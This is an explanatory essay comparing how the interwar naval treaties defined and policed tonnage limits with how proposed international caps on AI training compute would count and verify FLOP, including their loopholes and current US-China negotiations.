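# Interwar naval treaties and the verification of limits on AI training compute

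## What the naval treaties limited and what a compute cap would limit

Between 1922 and 1936 the largest naval powers signed a series of treaties that limited how many tons of battleship each could own, how heavy a single ship could be, and how large a gun it could carry. A compute cap, proposed in the 2020s, would forbid anyone to train an AI model with more than a stated amount of computation. States would check on one another mainly by tracking the specialised chips that do the computing. No such cap exists yet. The naval treaties ran for fifteen years, with some cheating, and eventually collapsed. Several people who write about AI agreements have looked to them for precedents.

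The naval treaties and a compute cap both limit something that people can weigh or count and that usually rises with the danger, because the danger governments worry about (a stronger enemy fleet, an AI system that nobody can control) is itself hard to measure. The treaties used tonnage as a proxy for fighting power, and a compute cap would use the number of arithmetic operations in training as a proxy for what a model can do.

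### The naval treaties

The push for naval limits came largely from the cost of building warships. In the United States, Senator William Borah introduced a resolution calling on the president to invite Britain and Japan to a conference on cutting "naval expenditures and building programs". Congress adopted it overwhelmingly, and according to *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* in The National Interest, the vote forced President Harding to act. The preamble to the resulting treaty states two aims, the general peace and a reduction in "the burdens of competition in armament".

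The conference opened in Washington on 12 November 1921, and the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, began by offering to scrap American ships. According to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2012), the United States would give up 15 ships under construction and 15 older ones, 846,000 tons in all, if Britain gave up 583,000 tons and Japan 449,000. Hughes also wanted work on all capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) to stop immediately, and no new ones to be built for ten years.

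Ninety days of bargaining followed. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the British and Japanese welcomed the pause in building but objected to the 5:5:3 ratio that Hughes proposed for the American, British and Japanese fleets. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, explains that Japanese planners had calculated they needed 70 per cent of the strength of either rival. Japan eventually accepted the 60 per cent that the ratio gave it. The treaty also froze fortifications and naval bases on many of the three powers' Pacific islands, though not on Hawaii. This freeze made it harder for the United States or Britain to attack across the ocean.

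The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed on 6 February 1922. The State Department's documentary series Foreign Relations of the United States prints the text under *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), and the totals in it are these:

| Power | Capital ships kept in 1922 | Ceiling on total capital ship tonnage | Ceiling on total aircraft carrier tonnage |
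|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 22 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

Tonnage here means standard displacement, the weight of a ship complete and manned but without fuel or reserve feed water. Histories often put France and Italy at 1.75 each to Britain's 5, as the U.S. Naval Institute (1991) does, but the treaty's own totals work out to 1.67.

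Totals of this kind are quantitative limits. The treaty also set qualitative limits, which applied to each ship regardless of who owned it. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Aircraft carriers could reach 27,000 tons, and each navy was allowed two larger ones. Other warships, which in practice meant cruisers, could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches. The 1922 treaty did not limit how many cruisers a power could build.

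The powers made allowances for existing ships. Britain kept the battlecruiser *Hood*, which at 41,200 tons was well over the new maximum. Because the ceilings on total tonnage applied to replacement ships, the British fleet could remain at 558,950 tons until its older vessels wore out. No power could lay down a new capital ship until November 1931, except for two that Britain was allowed at once and some replacements for France and Italy. Even so, the United States alone gave up 771,000 tons.

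Three further agreements followed. In April 1930 the powers met in London and extended the pause on building capital ships to the end of 1936. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, as reproduced by NavWeaps, required the United States to dispose of three more capital ships, Britain five and Japan one. It also capped these three navies' total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, which the 1922 treaty had not done.

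Germany was outside the Washington and London system because the Treaty of Versailles limited it to six armoured ships, six light cruisers, twelve destroyers and twelve torpedo boats, and banned submarines. In 1935 Hitler began building submarines despite the ban. Britain then agreed that Germany could have a fleet of up to 35 per cent of British strength if it followed the Washington and London rules. Naval Gazing (2019) attributes this agreement partly to British unease about the harshness of Versailles.

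Britain, France and the United States signed the last of the treaties in March 1936, again in London. Japan did not sign, having given notice in 1934 that it was leaving the Washington treaty. The new treaty dropped the limits on each navy's total tonnage and kept only those on the size and guns of each ship. The treaties of 1922 and 1930 expired on 31 December 1936, and the war that began in 1939 ended the remaining limits.

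### Training compute

A current AI model is a set of hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers, called weights (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). In training, a computer runs data through the model, compares the output with a target and adjusts the weights slightly, repeating this an enormous number of times. These steps consist of additions and multiplications, each of which is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The total number of FLOPs a developer uses to produce a model is its training compute.

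Developers train AI models on AI chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic that training requires. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Large developers use thousands at a time, connected in data centres that supply power and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that 10,000 H100s draw roughly 10 megawatts. At the 2025 price, those chips alone would cost about $300 million.

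A cap would limit compute rather than dangerous abilities partly because the abilities can't be seen from outside. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), point out that a weapon with clever software can look exactly like one without it, and that a state could load different software the day after inspectors left. Building another missile takes far longer. They note that some Cold War treaties dealt with a similar difficulty by banning whole classes of missile, because another state could see a missile more easily than it could learn whether the warhead was nuclear. AI negotiators could similarly limit chips, which are physical objects. A frontier developer needs a great many chips together, so a control regime can still work if some are smuggled, since fifty chips, for example, are far too few to train a frontier model.

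Few firms can make AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch firm ASML alone builds the machines that print the finest circuits. A treaty body could monitor the factories of so few companies, but hardly every programmer.

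Compute has also been a large part of how AI got better. Lamberth and Scharre cite a ten-billionfold growth in the compute used to train leading models between 2010 and 2022. But they note that a trained model needs much less computing power to run than to train, and that anyone who steals or downloads one skips the training. Meta's LLaMA model, for example, leaked onto a public message board in 2023 despite the company's restrictions. A cap therefore has to limit training, since it would have little effect otherwise. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given ability, so Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects AI to keep improving even under a cap set below today's common practice. A cap would slow the growth of AI abilities but not stop it.

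### How long a training run takes

The size of a run, the number of chips and the time it takes hang together in one line of arithmetic:

T = C / (N × P × u)

T is the training time in seconds, and C is the total FLOP. N is the number of chips, and P is the peak speed of each in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). u is the share of that peak the chips achieve in practice, which is always less than one because they spend part of the time waiting for data and for each other.

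An H100 has a peak of about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, and half of the peak is a reasonable guess for u. At that rate, 16 H100s perform 1.6 × 10^16 useful operations a second and would finish a run of 10^22 FLOP in 625,000 seconds, or a little over seven days. Scher and colleagues also estimate about a week. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take about two years on the same 16 chips and about 28 hours on 10,000.

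A small cluster can exceed any limit on total FLOP if it runs long enough, so a violator may not need much equipment. This is one reason several proposals limit the number or speed of chips as well as the size of a training run.

### The proposed ceilings

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) drafted a treaty whose main provision banned developing AI systems above an agreed amount of compute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports that they commonly set a threshold of training compute and regulate anything that exceeds it.

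Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight later proposals. Four deal mainly with verification and do not specify a number for the cap. The other four do: Scher and colleagues' proposal, Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* (2025) and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025). Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation that expects superintelligent AI to be fatal if built with current methods.

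| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Computing speed prohibited above | Monitoring or a licence required from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for further training of an existing model) | none given | 10^22 FLOP; 16 H100s |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP; 10^17 FLOP/s |
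| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP; 10^18 FLOP/s |

In 1921 the argument over Japan's fleet was about whether it should be 60 or 70 per cent the size of America's. The proposed limits on training compute differ by a factor of a thousand, even though they all come from people who want a cap. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities, and they choose a low number because they think setting the cap too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

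Two of the proposals prohibit training runs above the same total, 10^27 FLOP, but set different ceilings on speed. A data centre running at Miotti and colleagues' maximum speed would take 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to reach that total. At Aguirre's maximum, it would take less than four months. An inspector would therefore have about ten times as long to notice a breach under Miotti and colleagues' proposal as under Aguirre's.

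A cap on the size of a training run most resembles the 35,000-ton rule. Both are qualitative limits, which set a maximum for each item, so a developer could conduct any number of runs just below the cap. None of the four totals in the table limits how much computing capacity a country may own. The closest equivalent to the Royal Navy's 525,000 tons would be a ceiling on chip production, which Koopmanschap and Barten find only in the proposals by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Scher and colleagues.

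A single ceiling for all parties has one political advantage over a ratio, which is that no government has to sign a treaty rating its country at three-fifths of another. The parties would still start from unequal positions. Finke puts the United States about seven months ahead of China in model quality, and a rule that stops both where they stand would partly preserve that lead, much as the building pause preserved the order of the fleets in 1922.

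The Washington treaty cut fleets that were already afloat or under construction. Of the four proposals, Scher and colleagues' is the one that clearly sets a limit below what already exists. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI its gpt-oss-120B with about 5 × 10^24, so the 10^24 cap would have made both illegal, and both were already public when the proposal appeared. But the draft leaves existing models in use and forbids only new training above the cap. Unlike a battleship, which can be sunk or broken up, a model that people have downloaded would be close to impossible to scrap.

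### Earlier uses of the naval precedent

A version of MIRI's draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes notes on historical precedents. One note points out that the Washington treaty lists the ships to be scrapped by name, and another cites the 1991 START treaty, which limited each side to 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads. The naval precedent supports the point that great powers have accepted very specific obligations in writing. It helps less with the harder part of a compute cap, which is identifying the training runs to be limited. The five navies each had at most a few dozen capital ships, all of them well known, whereas a treaty cannot list a training run by name before someone declares it.

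Lamberth and Scharre place the treaties of 1922, 1930 and 1936 in a series of agreements, beginning in 1868, in which governments tried to control the weapons of the industrial age. They think that period is the closest parallel to the present problem with military AI. The agreements restricted particular weapons, or particular uses of them, but did not try to stop the spread of the underlying science. They often failed because the negotiators guessed wrong about how the technology would develop. The evidence for this comes mostly from poison gas, submarines and aircraft, however, and Lamberth and Scharre do little more than mention warships. Leading powers met more than 15 times between 1868 and 1938 to discuss arms control, which the two take as a sign of how much patience even modest results require.

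Finke compared the Washington treaty's termination terms with those of other agreements, from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to the Montreal Protocol, to work out how a cap on training compute should eventually be relaxed. He found that none of them set out conditions under which the treaty would end because it had achieved its purpose. Their terms cover states that want to leave early. He recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation specifies when AI development can safely resume.

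*AI Dialogue with China*, from the think tank R Street, uses the same treaty as a warning. It advises the United States to talk to Beijing but sign nothing, arguing that a party can leave a treaty and build as it likes while its former partners remain bound. That description fits the 1922 treaty poorly, because under Article XXIII notice from any one power ended the treaty for all five. Britain and the United States were constrained after 1936 because they chose to sign a new treaty without Japan and were reluctant to spend. R Street's other worry, that a party could stay in the treaty and build in secret, is harder to answer from the text, which provided for no inspectors.

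### Negotiations as of December 2026

No state has adopted a cap on total training compute, and published accounts of talks between the United States and China do not mention one being negotiated. The compute figures in existing laws are reporting thresholds. A developer that exceeds them must meet certain duties but may still train the model.

On 26 September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026), and a further round of dialogue was due in November. Days earlier, Campbell (*The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, 2026) had judged that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but that narrower cooperation on the worst risks was possible. Events since then bear him out. When the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi Jinping urged coordination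 on safety, while Donald Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026). But the dispute over AI chips, which a compute cap would have to track, and American export controls remained open (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen*, 2026).

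The American government wanted a naval treaty in 1921, and Hughes opened the conference by offering to scrap American ships. Scher and colleagues' plan needs the United States and China to lead together, but the American government does not want such a deal now, and in November its president was against global rules in principle.

The United States has seen more movement. In late July over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *How to pace the US frontier* by proposing domestic rules that could later grow into international ones. In Congress, Bernie Sanders, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Greg Casar back a Ban Superintelligence Act. Wilkins (2026) describes a draft of it in *Democrats Considering Crackdown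 That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. Developers would need a permit for work on "advanced" AI, and a new federal department would define "advanced" and could change the definition as the technology changed. Congress has not passed the act.

The Keeping Human Control of AI Act, a California bill of 7 December 2026, is the measure closest to a ceiling on compute. Unlike the proposals in the table, it would cap the share of a company's computing power that goes into AI systems that build their own successors. A company could still train a model of any size. Focal News reported in *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) that the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving developers, that independent evaluators would verify their monthly reports, and that the state's emergency services office would review the cap every quarter.

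## Defining the unit: standard displacement and training FLOP

A ship's displacement is the weight of the water it pushes aside, which equals the weight of the ship and everything on board. A battleship that takes on 3,000 tons of oil therefore displaces 3,000 tons more. A ceiling of 35,000 tons means little until the parties agree on what is on board when they measure. A ceiling in FLOP has the same problem, because a developer does a lot of computing to produce a finished model and only some of it is clearly training.

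### Why fuel did not count

One option in 1922 was to measure each ship's displacement with all, two-thirds or half of its fuel, water, ammunition and provisions on board. According to Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), the American delegates objected because their warships had to cross the Pacific and so needed much more fuel than, for example, an Italian ship built for the Mediterranean. If fuel counted towards the limit, American designers would have to give up guns or armour to get enough range.

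The compromise was standard displacement, which the treaty text in Foreign Relations of the United States defines as the displacement of a ship "complete, fully manned, engined, and equipped ready for sea", including ammunition, stores and fresh water for the crew, but "without fuel or reserve feed water on board". Reserve feed water is spare water for the boilers, and a ship needs more of both it and fuel for a longer voyage. The rule still put long-range ships at some disadvantage, because larger tanks need a larger hull, and the hull counts toward displacement.

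Each navy still had to decide how much of everything else a ship carried. In January 1931 Commander Bellairs, a member of Parliament, asked the Admiralty how it worked out its figures. According to its replies in Hansard (1931), the parliamentary record, the Admiralty allowed 320 pounds for each man and his belongings, the usual number of rounds for each gun, and enough provisions for the ship's intended service. It did not know what other navies allowed for any of these. At 320 pounds each, 1,300 men come to 186 tons, only about half a per cent of a 35,000-ton ship. A 16-inch shell weighs about a ton, so adding or removing twenty rounds for each of nine guns would make a similar difference.

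Ships completed before the treaty kept the tonnage their own navies had recorded. In a parliamentary question in Hansard (1929), Sir Cyril Cobb assumed that the new measure would considerably reduce the recorded tonnage of every nation's pre-war ships. If he was right, a navy that replaced an old ship with a new one of the same official tonnage got a heavier ship.

### Water in the hulls of *Nelson* and *Rodney*

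The two battleships that Britain could build at once became *Nelson* and *Rodney*. Naval Gazing's *G3 and Nelson* describes their torpedo protection, which included compartments that the crew could fill with water. Filling them added 2,870 tons, lowered the ship 23 inches and slowed it by about a third of a knot. The British maintained that this water was not part of the ship's standard load and so did not count.

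Navypedia gives the ships' standard displacements as 33,313 and 33,730 tons. With the water included, they come to about 36,200 and 36,600 tons, so the ships met the 35,000-ton limit only if the water was excluded.

The definition excludes only fuel and reserve feed water, and protective water is neither. It includes stores and implements "of every description" that a ship would carry in war, when its crew would certainly want torpedo protection. In Britain's favor, water that a crew lets into a compartment when it expects an attack is not obviously a "store" or an "implement". Most of the other powers worked out what the British were doing, but the British attempt to conceal it suggests that they did not expect this argument to persuade anyone.

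Those powers could have settled the matter in two later treaties. The 1930 treaty, reproduced by NavWeaps, has a separate definition for submarines that excludes "ballast water of any kind", but it keeps the 1922 rule for surface ships. NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* shows that Britain, France and the United States kept that rule again in 1936. A critic of the British could say that the negotiators knew how to exclude water explicitly when they wanted to. A defender could reply that the other powers knew about *Nelson* and did not change the wording for surface ships.

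### Three thousand tons of added protection

Limits on new ships would have achieved little if a navy could rebuild its old ones into something better. A New Zealand parliamentary paper of 1922 describes the treaty's rules on reconstruction as a guard against such evasion. A navy could rebuild a ship only to protect it against air or submarine attack. It could add thicker deck armour or a bulge, an extra outer layer of hull that keeps a torpedo's explosion away from the ship's vital parts. These additions could not exceed 3,000 tons per ship. With exceptions for France, Italy and the British battlecruiser *Renown*, a navy could not alter the side armour or the "calibre, number or general type of mounting" of the main guns.

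The clause permits an alteration based on its purpose, but the delegates seem not to have realised that armour can serve several purposes at once. As Naval Gazing points out, deck armour fitted against bombs also helps in a long-range gun duel, when shells come down steeply.

The United States then applied the clause to aircraft carriers. Each power could build two carriers of up to 33,000 tons and could convert them from capital ships it would otherwise have to scrap. The US Navy converted two unfinished battlecruisers, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, but found that it could not make them effective carriers within 33,000 tons. According to Naval Gazing, the navy held that the 3,000-ton allowance applied to them as well. Each ship displaced 36,000 tons, but the navy listed them at 33,000, with an asterisk, for nearly their whole careers.

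The wording partly supports this reading, since the clause mentions carriers as well as capital ships. But the clause applies to "retained" ships that a navy reconstructs, and the American ships were unfinished hulls otherwise due for scrapping. The article on large carriers also sets its own maximum of 33,000 tons and does not mention an additional allowance. The American reading also left the United States more tonnage for other carriers. With two carriers listed at 33,000 tons each, it had 69,000 tons left of its 135,000-ton carrier limit, rather than the 63,000 it would have had with two at 36,000.

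Britain and the United States argued over the words "general type of mounting". Better fire control, the equipment that works out where to aim, let ships hit targets further away, but older guns could reach them only if their mountings were altered to let the barrels tilt higher. Naval Gazing says that the Americans at first took the clause to forbid this, that the British did not, and that the Americans later accepted the British reading. The account is a footnote that cites no diplomatic papers, so the sequence is less certain than the disagreement. Both readings are reasonable. A mounting that tilts further is arguably still the same type, but it gives the guns longer range, and the clause was meant to stop old ships from gaining fighting power.

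### Estimating a training run

For most language models, a developer can estimate training compute from two numbers before the run begins:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are mainly the model's weights. Tokens are pieces of the training text, usually words or parts of words. To make a prediction, the model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Working back from the error to calculate how to adjust each parameter takes about four more.

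The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply this formula to several existing models. For one with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, the formula gives about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. It suits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. If a model uses only a tenth of its parameters for each token, using the total parameter count overstates the compute roughly tenfold.

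A developer may instead calculate C from the hardware by rearranging the earlier formula for training time, T = C / (N × P × u). In the guidelines' example, a model that needed 370,000 hours of H100 time, with the chips assumed to run at half their peak, used 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Either method is acceptable if the developer judges the result accurate to within 30 per cent. The disputed water in *Nelson* came to less than 9 per cent, whereas 30 per cent of a 35,000-ton battleship is 10,500 tons, more than the largest cruiser the 1922 treaty allowed.

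The two methods can also give different answers for the same run. To save memory, chips often discard intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. The European Commission does not count this repeated work. But a developer who repeats the whole prediction step performs eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, so a total measured from the hardware would be a third higher than the formula's.

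### What one operation is

Chips can do arithmetic on numbers stored in 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits. Using fewer bits makes the arithmetic faster but less precise. An H100's peak speed is twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. There is no fixed rate for converting 8-bit operations into 16-bit ones, because the value of an 8-bit operation depends on how well the model trains with it. The naval negotiators could convert tonnage exactly, because France gave its figures in metric tons of 1,000 kilograms and the treaty used tons of 1,016 kilograms.

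The European Commission counts every operation as one, whatever its precision. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses the raw number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Under that rule, a 32-bit operation counts as two if it is equivalent to two 16-bit ones, but an 8-bit operation still counts as one.

The term "floating-point" is a possible loophole. Computers can also calculate with integers, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, notes that people measure compute in both kinds of operation. A developer who did part of a run in integer arithmetic could argue that this part did not count towards a limit written in FLOP. That would be harder to argue under the draft by Scher and colleagues, which defines FLOP by "the number of mathematical operations done".

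### Which computing counts as training

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that published figures for training compute follow no agreed standard and usually cover only the final pre-training run, in which a model learns from a very large and general body of data. After pre-training, developers usually fine-tune the model on smaller, selected sets of data. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well. Some training data may be synthetic, meaning an AI model generated it.

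The European Union needed a rule for counting training compute because its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk" and gives its developer extra duties. The European Commission tells developers that they should generally count all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Scher and colleagues instead define a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters.

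| Computing done for | European Commission | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts; a single run after pre-training may not exceed 10^23 FLOP |
| Writing synthetic data | Counts, including rejected samples, unless the data are public | No rule on counting it |
| Experiments and discarded runs | Does not count if it only taught people something | Counts for large searches that update parameters |
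| Earlier training of weights that the developer reuses | Counts | No rule on adding it; further training of older models has the 10^23 limit |
| Training a larger model that the new one imitates | Does not count | No rule on counting it |

Compute used to generate synthetic training data counts toward the total, even for samples the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count, because the developer needed all of them to find the 10. Public synthetic data is exempt because a developer may be unable to tell it from other public text. A developer close to the threshold could therefore publish its own synthetic data and stop counting it, though competitors could then use the data too.

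A developer who starts from an existing model's weights, or merges the weights of several models, must add the compute used to train each one to the new model's total. But when a developer uses distillation, which trains a new model to imitate a larger one, the European Commission does not require them to count the larger model's training compute.

Under a cap, the parent would itself have to stay within the limit, so this exemption would matter most for models older than the cap. Scher and colleagues estimate that there were between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, and their draft leaves all of them in use. A developer could train a new model just below the cap to imitate one of these. The draft's main protection is a list of approved techniques, which any run above 10^22 FLOP must follow and which could exclude distillation.

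The limit of 10^23 FLOP on later training is also ambiguous. In the draft's text it covers any run after pre-training, but according to the commentary it is meant for models older than the agreement. Read literally, it would also let a developer divide 2 × 10^23 FLOP of reinforcement learning into three runs of about 7 × 10^22, because it applies to each run separately. Inspectors could still refuse, since each run would need their approval.

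A different company may do the later training. Under the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed, set a fixed threshold instead, under which fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new model.

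### One model on both sides of a limit

Suppose that a dense model has 10^11 parameters and that its developer trains it on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens. The formula gives

6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

which is a tenth below a limit of 10^25. The developer then spends 2 × 10^24 FLOP on reinforcement learning, and had earlier spent 10^24 on writing synthetic data. With both included, the total is 1.2 × 10^25 and the model is a fifth over the limit. The model is the same whichever total the developer reports.

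The compute for the synthetic data alone could be counted in several ways. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model of this size can write 5 trillion tokens with 10^24 FLOP. If the developer keeps one token in ten and counts only the compute used to write those, the data adds 10^23 FLOP instead of 10^24. If the developer publishes the data, it adds nothing under the European rule. Neither choice would bring the model under the limit, because the reinforcement learning is enough to put it over. The model would fall under the limit if the rule covered only the final pre-training run.

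The choice of rule changes this model's total by a third, whereas the disputes over *Nelson* and *Lexington* involved at most about 9 per cent of a ship's weight. A compute cap would therefore need a more detailed definition than the naval treaties had, and would need it before the first declarations came in.

### Who settles a dispute about wording

The 1922 treaty created no body that could rule on its meaning. It provided for a conference after eight years to consider technical developments, but until then each navy interpreted the treaty for itself, and the others could object if they noticed. In the European Union, the Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the law means, and the European Commission describes its guidelines as not legally binding. The Commission also warns in the guidelines that the list of exemptions may change as the technology does.

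MIRI, where Scher and colleagues work, concedes in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that counting FLOP still has technical ambiguities and needs more work. Under the draft treaty, a technical body would propose changes to the definitions, and the United States and China could each veto them, so either government could keep open a loophole that benefited it. But inspectors from both countries would have to approve any run above 10^22 FLOP in writing before it started, whereas no British official had to approve the plans for *Lexington*. The country that read the rules more strictly could therefore stop the other's run.

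## Building just outside the limit

A 9,900-ton ship fights about as well as a 10,100-ton ship, but under a 10,000-ton limit only the lighter one is legal. A navy therefore has a strong incentive to build as close to the limit as it can. It may also look for a type of ship that the limit does not cover. Navies did both between the wars. The chip company Nvidia did much the same after the United States restricted what it could sell to China in 2022, and AI developers would have similar reasons to do so under a compute cap.

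### Cruisers of 10,000 tons

Two short articles of the Washington treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns (His Majesty's Stationery Office, *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States*, 1924, the official British text). A ship that exceeded either limit counted as a capital ship, and the powers had agreed to build almost none of those until 1931.

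The negotiators based the limits of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns on the British *Hawkins* class, according to Naval Gazing, and these soon became the standard for new cruisers. The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, so making each one as large as possible did not reduce how many a navy could build. A navy that built a 7,000-ton cruiser with 6-inch guns had to expect it to meet a 10,000-ton one with 8-inch guns. Britain completed thirteen ships of the County class, most with eight 8-inch guns. The American *Pensacola* class had ten, although its ships came out at 9,100 tons, below the limit.

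This was a problem for Britain, which wanted 70 cruisers to protect its trade and could not afford that many at 10,000 tons each. Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) describes how the British tried to change the rule at a 1927 conference in Geneva by proposing a separate class of light cruisers, limited to 7,500 tons and 6-inch guns. The Americans wanted to limit each navy's cruisers to about 250,000 tons in total, less than half of what Britain needed for its 70, and the conference failed.

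The London treaty of 1930 divided cruisers into heavy and light only by the size of their guns. Britain could have 15 heavy cruisers, the United States 18 and Japan 12. For light cruisers, which had guns of up to 6.1 inches, the treaty limited total tonnage instead: 192,200 tons for Britain, 143,500 for the United States and 100,450 for Japan. A light cruiser could still weigh 10,000 tons. France and Italy refused to sign this part of the treaty because both were developing new types between a destroyer and a cruiser.

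In 1936 the remaining signatories reduced the maximum for new cruisers to 8,000 tons and 6.1-inch guns. They also banned capital ships under 17,500 tons, so that nobody could build another 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns and call it a capital ship. Any new ship over the cruiser tonnage limit would therefore have had to exceed it by at least 9,500 tons. War came too soon to show how well this gap between the two classes would have worked.

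### The carrier *Ryūjō*

The 1922 treaty, in the text held by the National Library of New Zealand, defined an aircraft carrier as a warship "in excess of 10,000 tons" designed only to carry aircraft. Smaller ships did not count towards a navy's carrier total. In November 1929 Japan laid down *Ryūjō*, a carrier of about 8,000 tons.

To keep the weight down, the designers gave the ship a light hull, no armour and a single hangar. The navy then doubled the number of aircraft it wanted on board to 48, so the designers added a second hangar above the first. The Naval Historical Center's *Ryujo (Aircraft Carrier, 1933-1942)* calls it "nominally" an 8,000-ton ship. The navy had to rebuild it in the mid-1930s because it was unsafe in the open ocean, and it then displaced about 10,400 tons, more than the limit it was meant to stay under.

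The 1930 treaty, which NavWeaps reproduces, removed the 10,000-ton threshold for carriers by extending the definition to any surface warship, "whatever its displacement", designed exclusively to carry aircraft. The powers signed it five months after Japan began building *Ryūjō*, whose tonnage would now count toward Japan's carrier limit. Japan completed no other carrier of this type. The gap took eight years to close, but only one ship had been planned around it.

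The same article allowed a cruiser to have a landing deck without counting as a carrier, as long as the navy had not designed or adapted the ship exclusively for aircraft. A ship with guns forward and a flight deck aft could therefore still count as a cruiser. The US Navy studied such ships in the 1930s but never built one.

The 1930 treaty also exempted surface warships of up to 600 tons. Those of up to 2,000 tons were exempt if they had no torpedoes, were designed for no more than 20 knots, and carried at most four guns above 3 inches, none of them above 6.1. Japan designed its *Chidori* class of torpedo boats to displace less than 600 tons and put so much armament on them that one capsized in 1934. The United States built two gunboats of the *Erie* class, at 2,000 tons and 20 knots, with four 6-inch guns. Both navies designed ships that just met the terms of an exemption, but vessels this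 small mattered far less than uncounted carriers would have.

### *Mogami*'s guns

Japan had already built or begun the twelve heavy cruisers it was allowed, so its next cruisers had to be light. The four ships of the *Mogami* class, begun between 1931 and 1934, each had fifteen 6.1-inch guns in five triple turrets. Japan declared them at 8,500 tons, though they weighed considerably more. The designers made sure the navy could later replace each triple turret with a twin 8-inch one. It did so from 1939, which gave Japan four more heavy cruisers than the 1930 treaty had allowed.

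As far as the guns went, this exploited a loophole and did not breach the treaty. The ships carried legal guns while the treaty was in force, and it expired at the end of 1936. The treaty classed a cruiser by the guns it carried, not those it could carry after a refit. The negotiators had been more careful about aircraft carriers, which could not be "designed and constructed for carrying a more powerful armament" than the rules allowed. A similar rule for cruisers would have made *Mogami*'s design illegal from the start, although another navy would have needed the drawings to prove it.

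The United States replied with the *Brooklyn* class, which also had fifteen 6-inch guns and weighed close to 10,000 tons. Britain had wanted a light class so that it could afford more ships, but the new rule encouraged navies to build light cruisers as big as heavy ones.

### Ships designed for conversion

Navies also need tankers, transports and repair ships, and the treaties mostly did not limit these. Under the 1922 treaty, a ship not built for fighting could exceed 10,000 tons. The 1930 treaty set conditions for the exemption. Among other things, the ship could not have armour, torpedoes, a means of landing aircraft, more than four guns above 3 inches, a design speed above 20 knots, or equipment for more than three aircraft.

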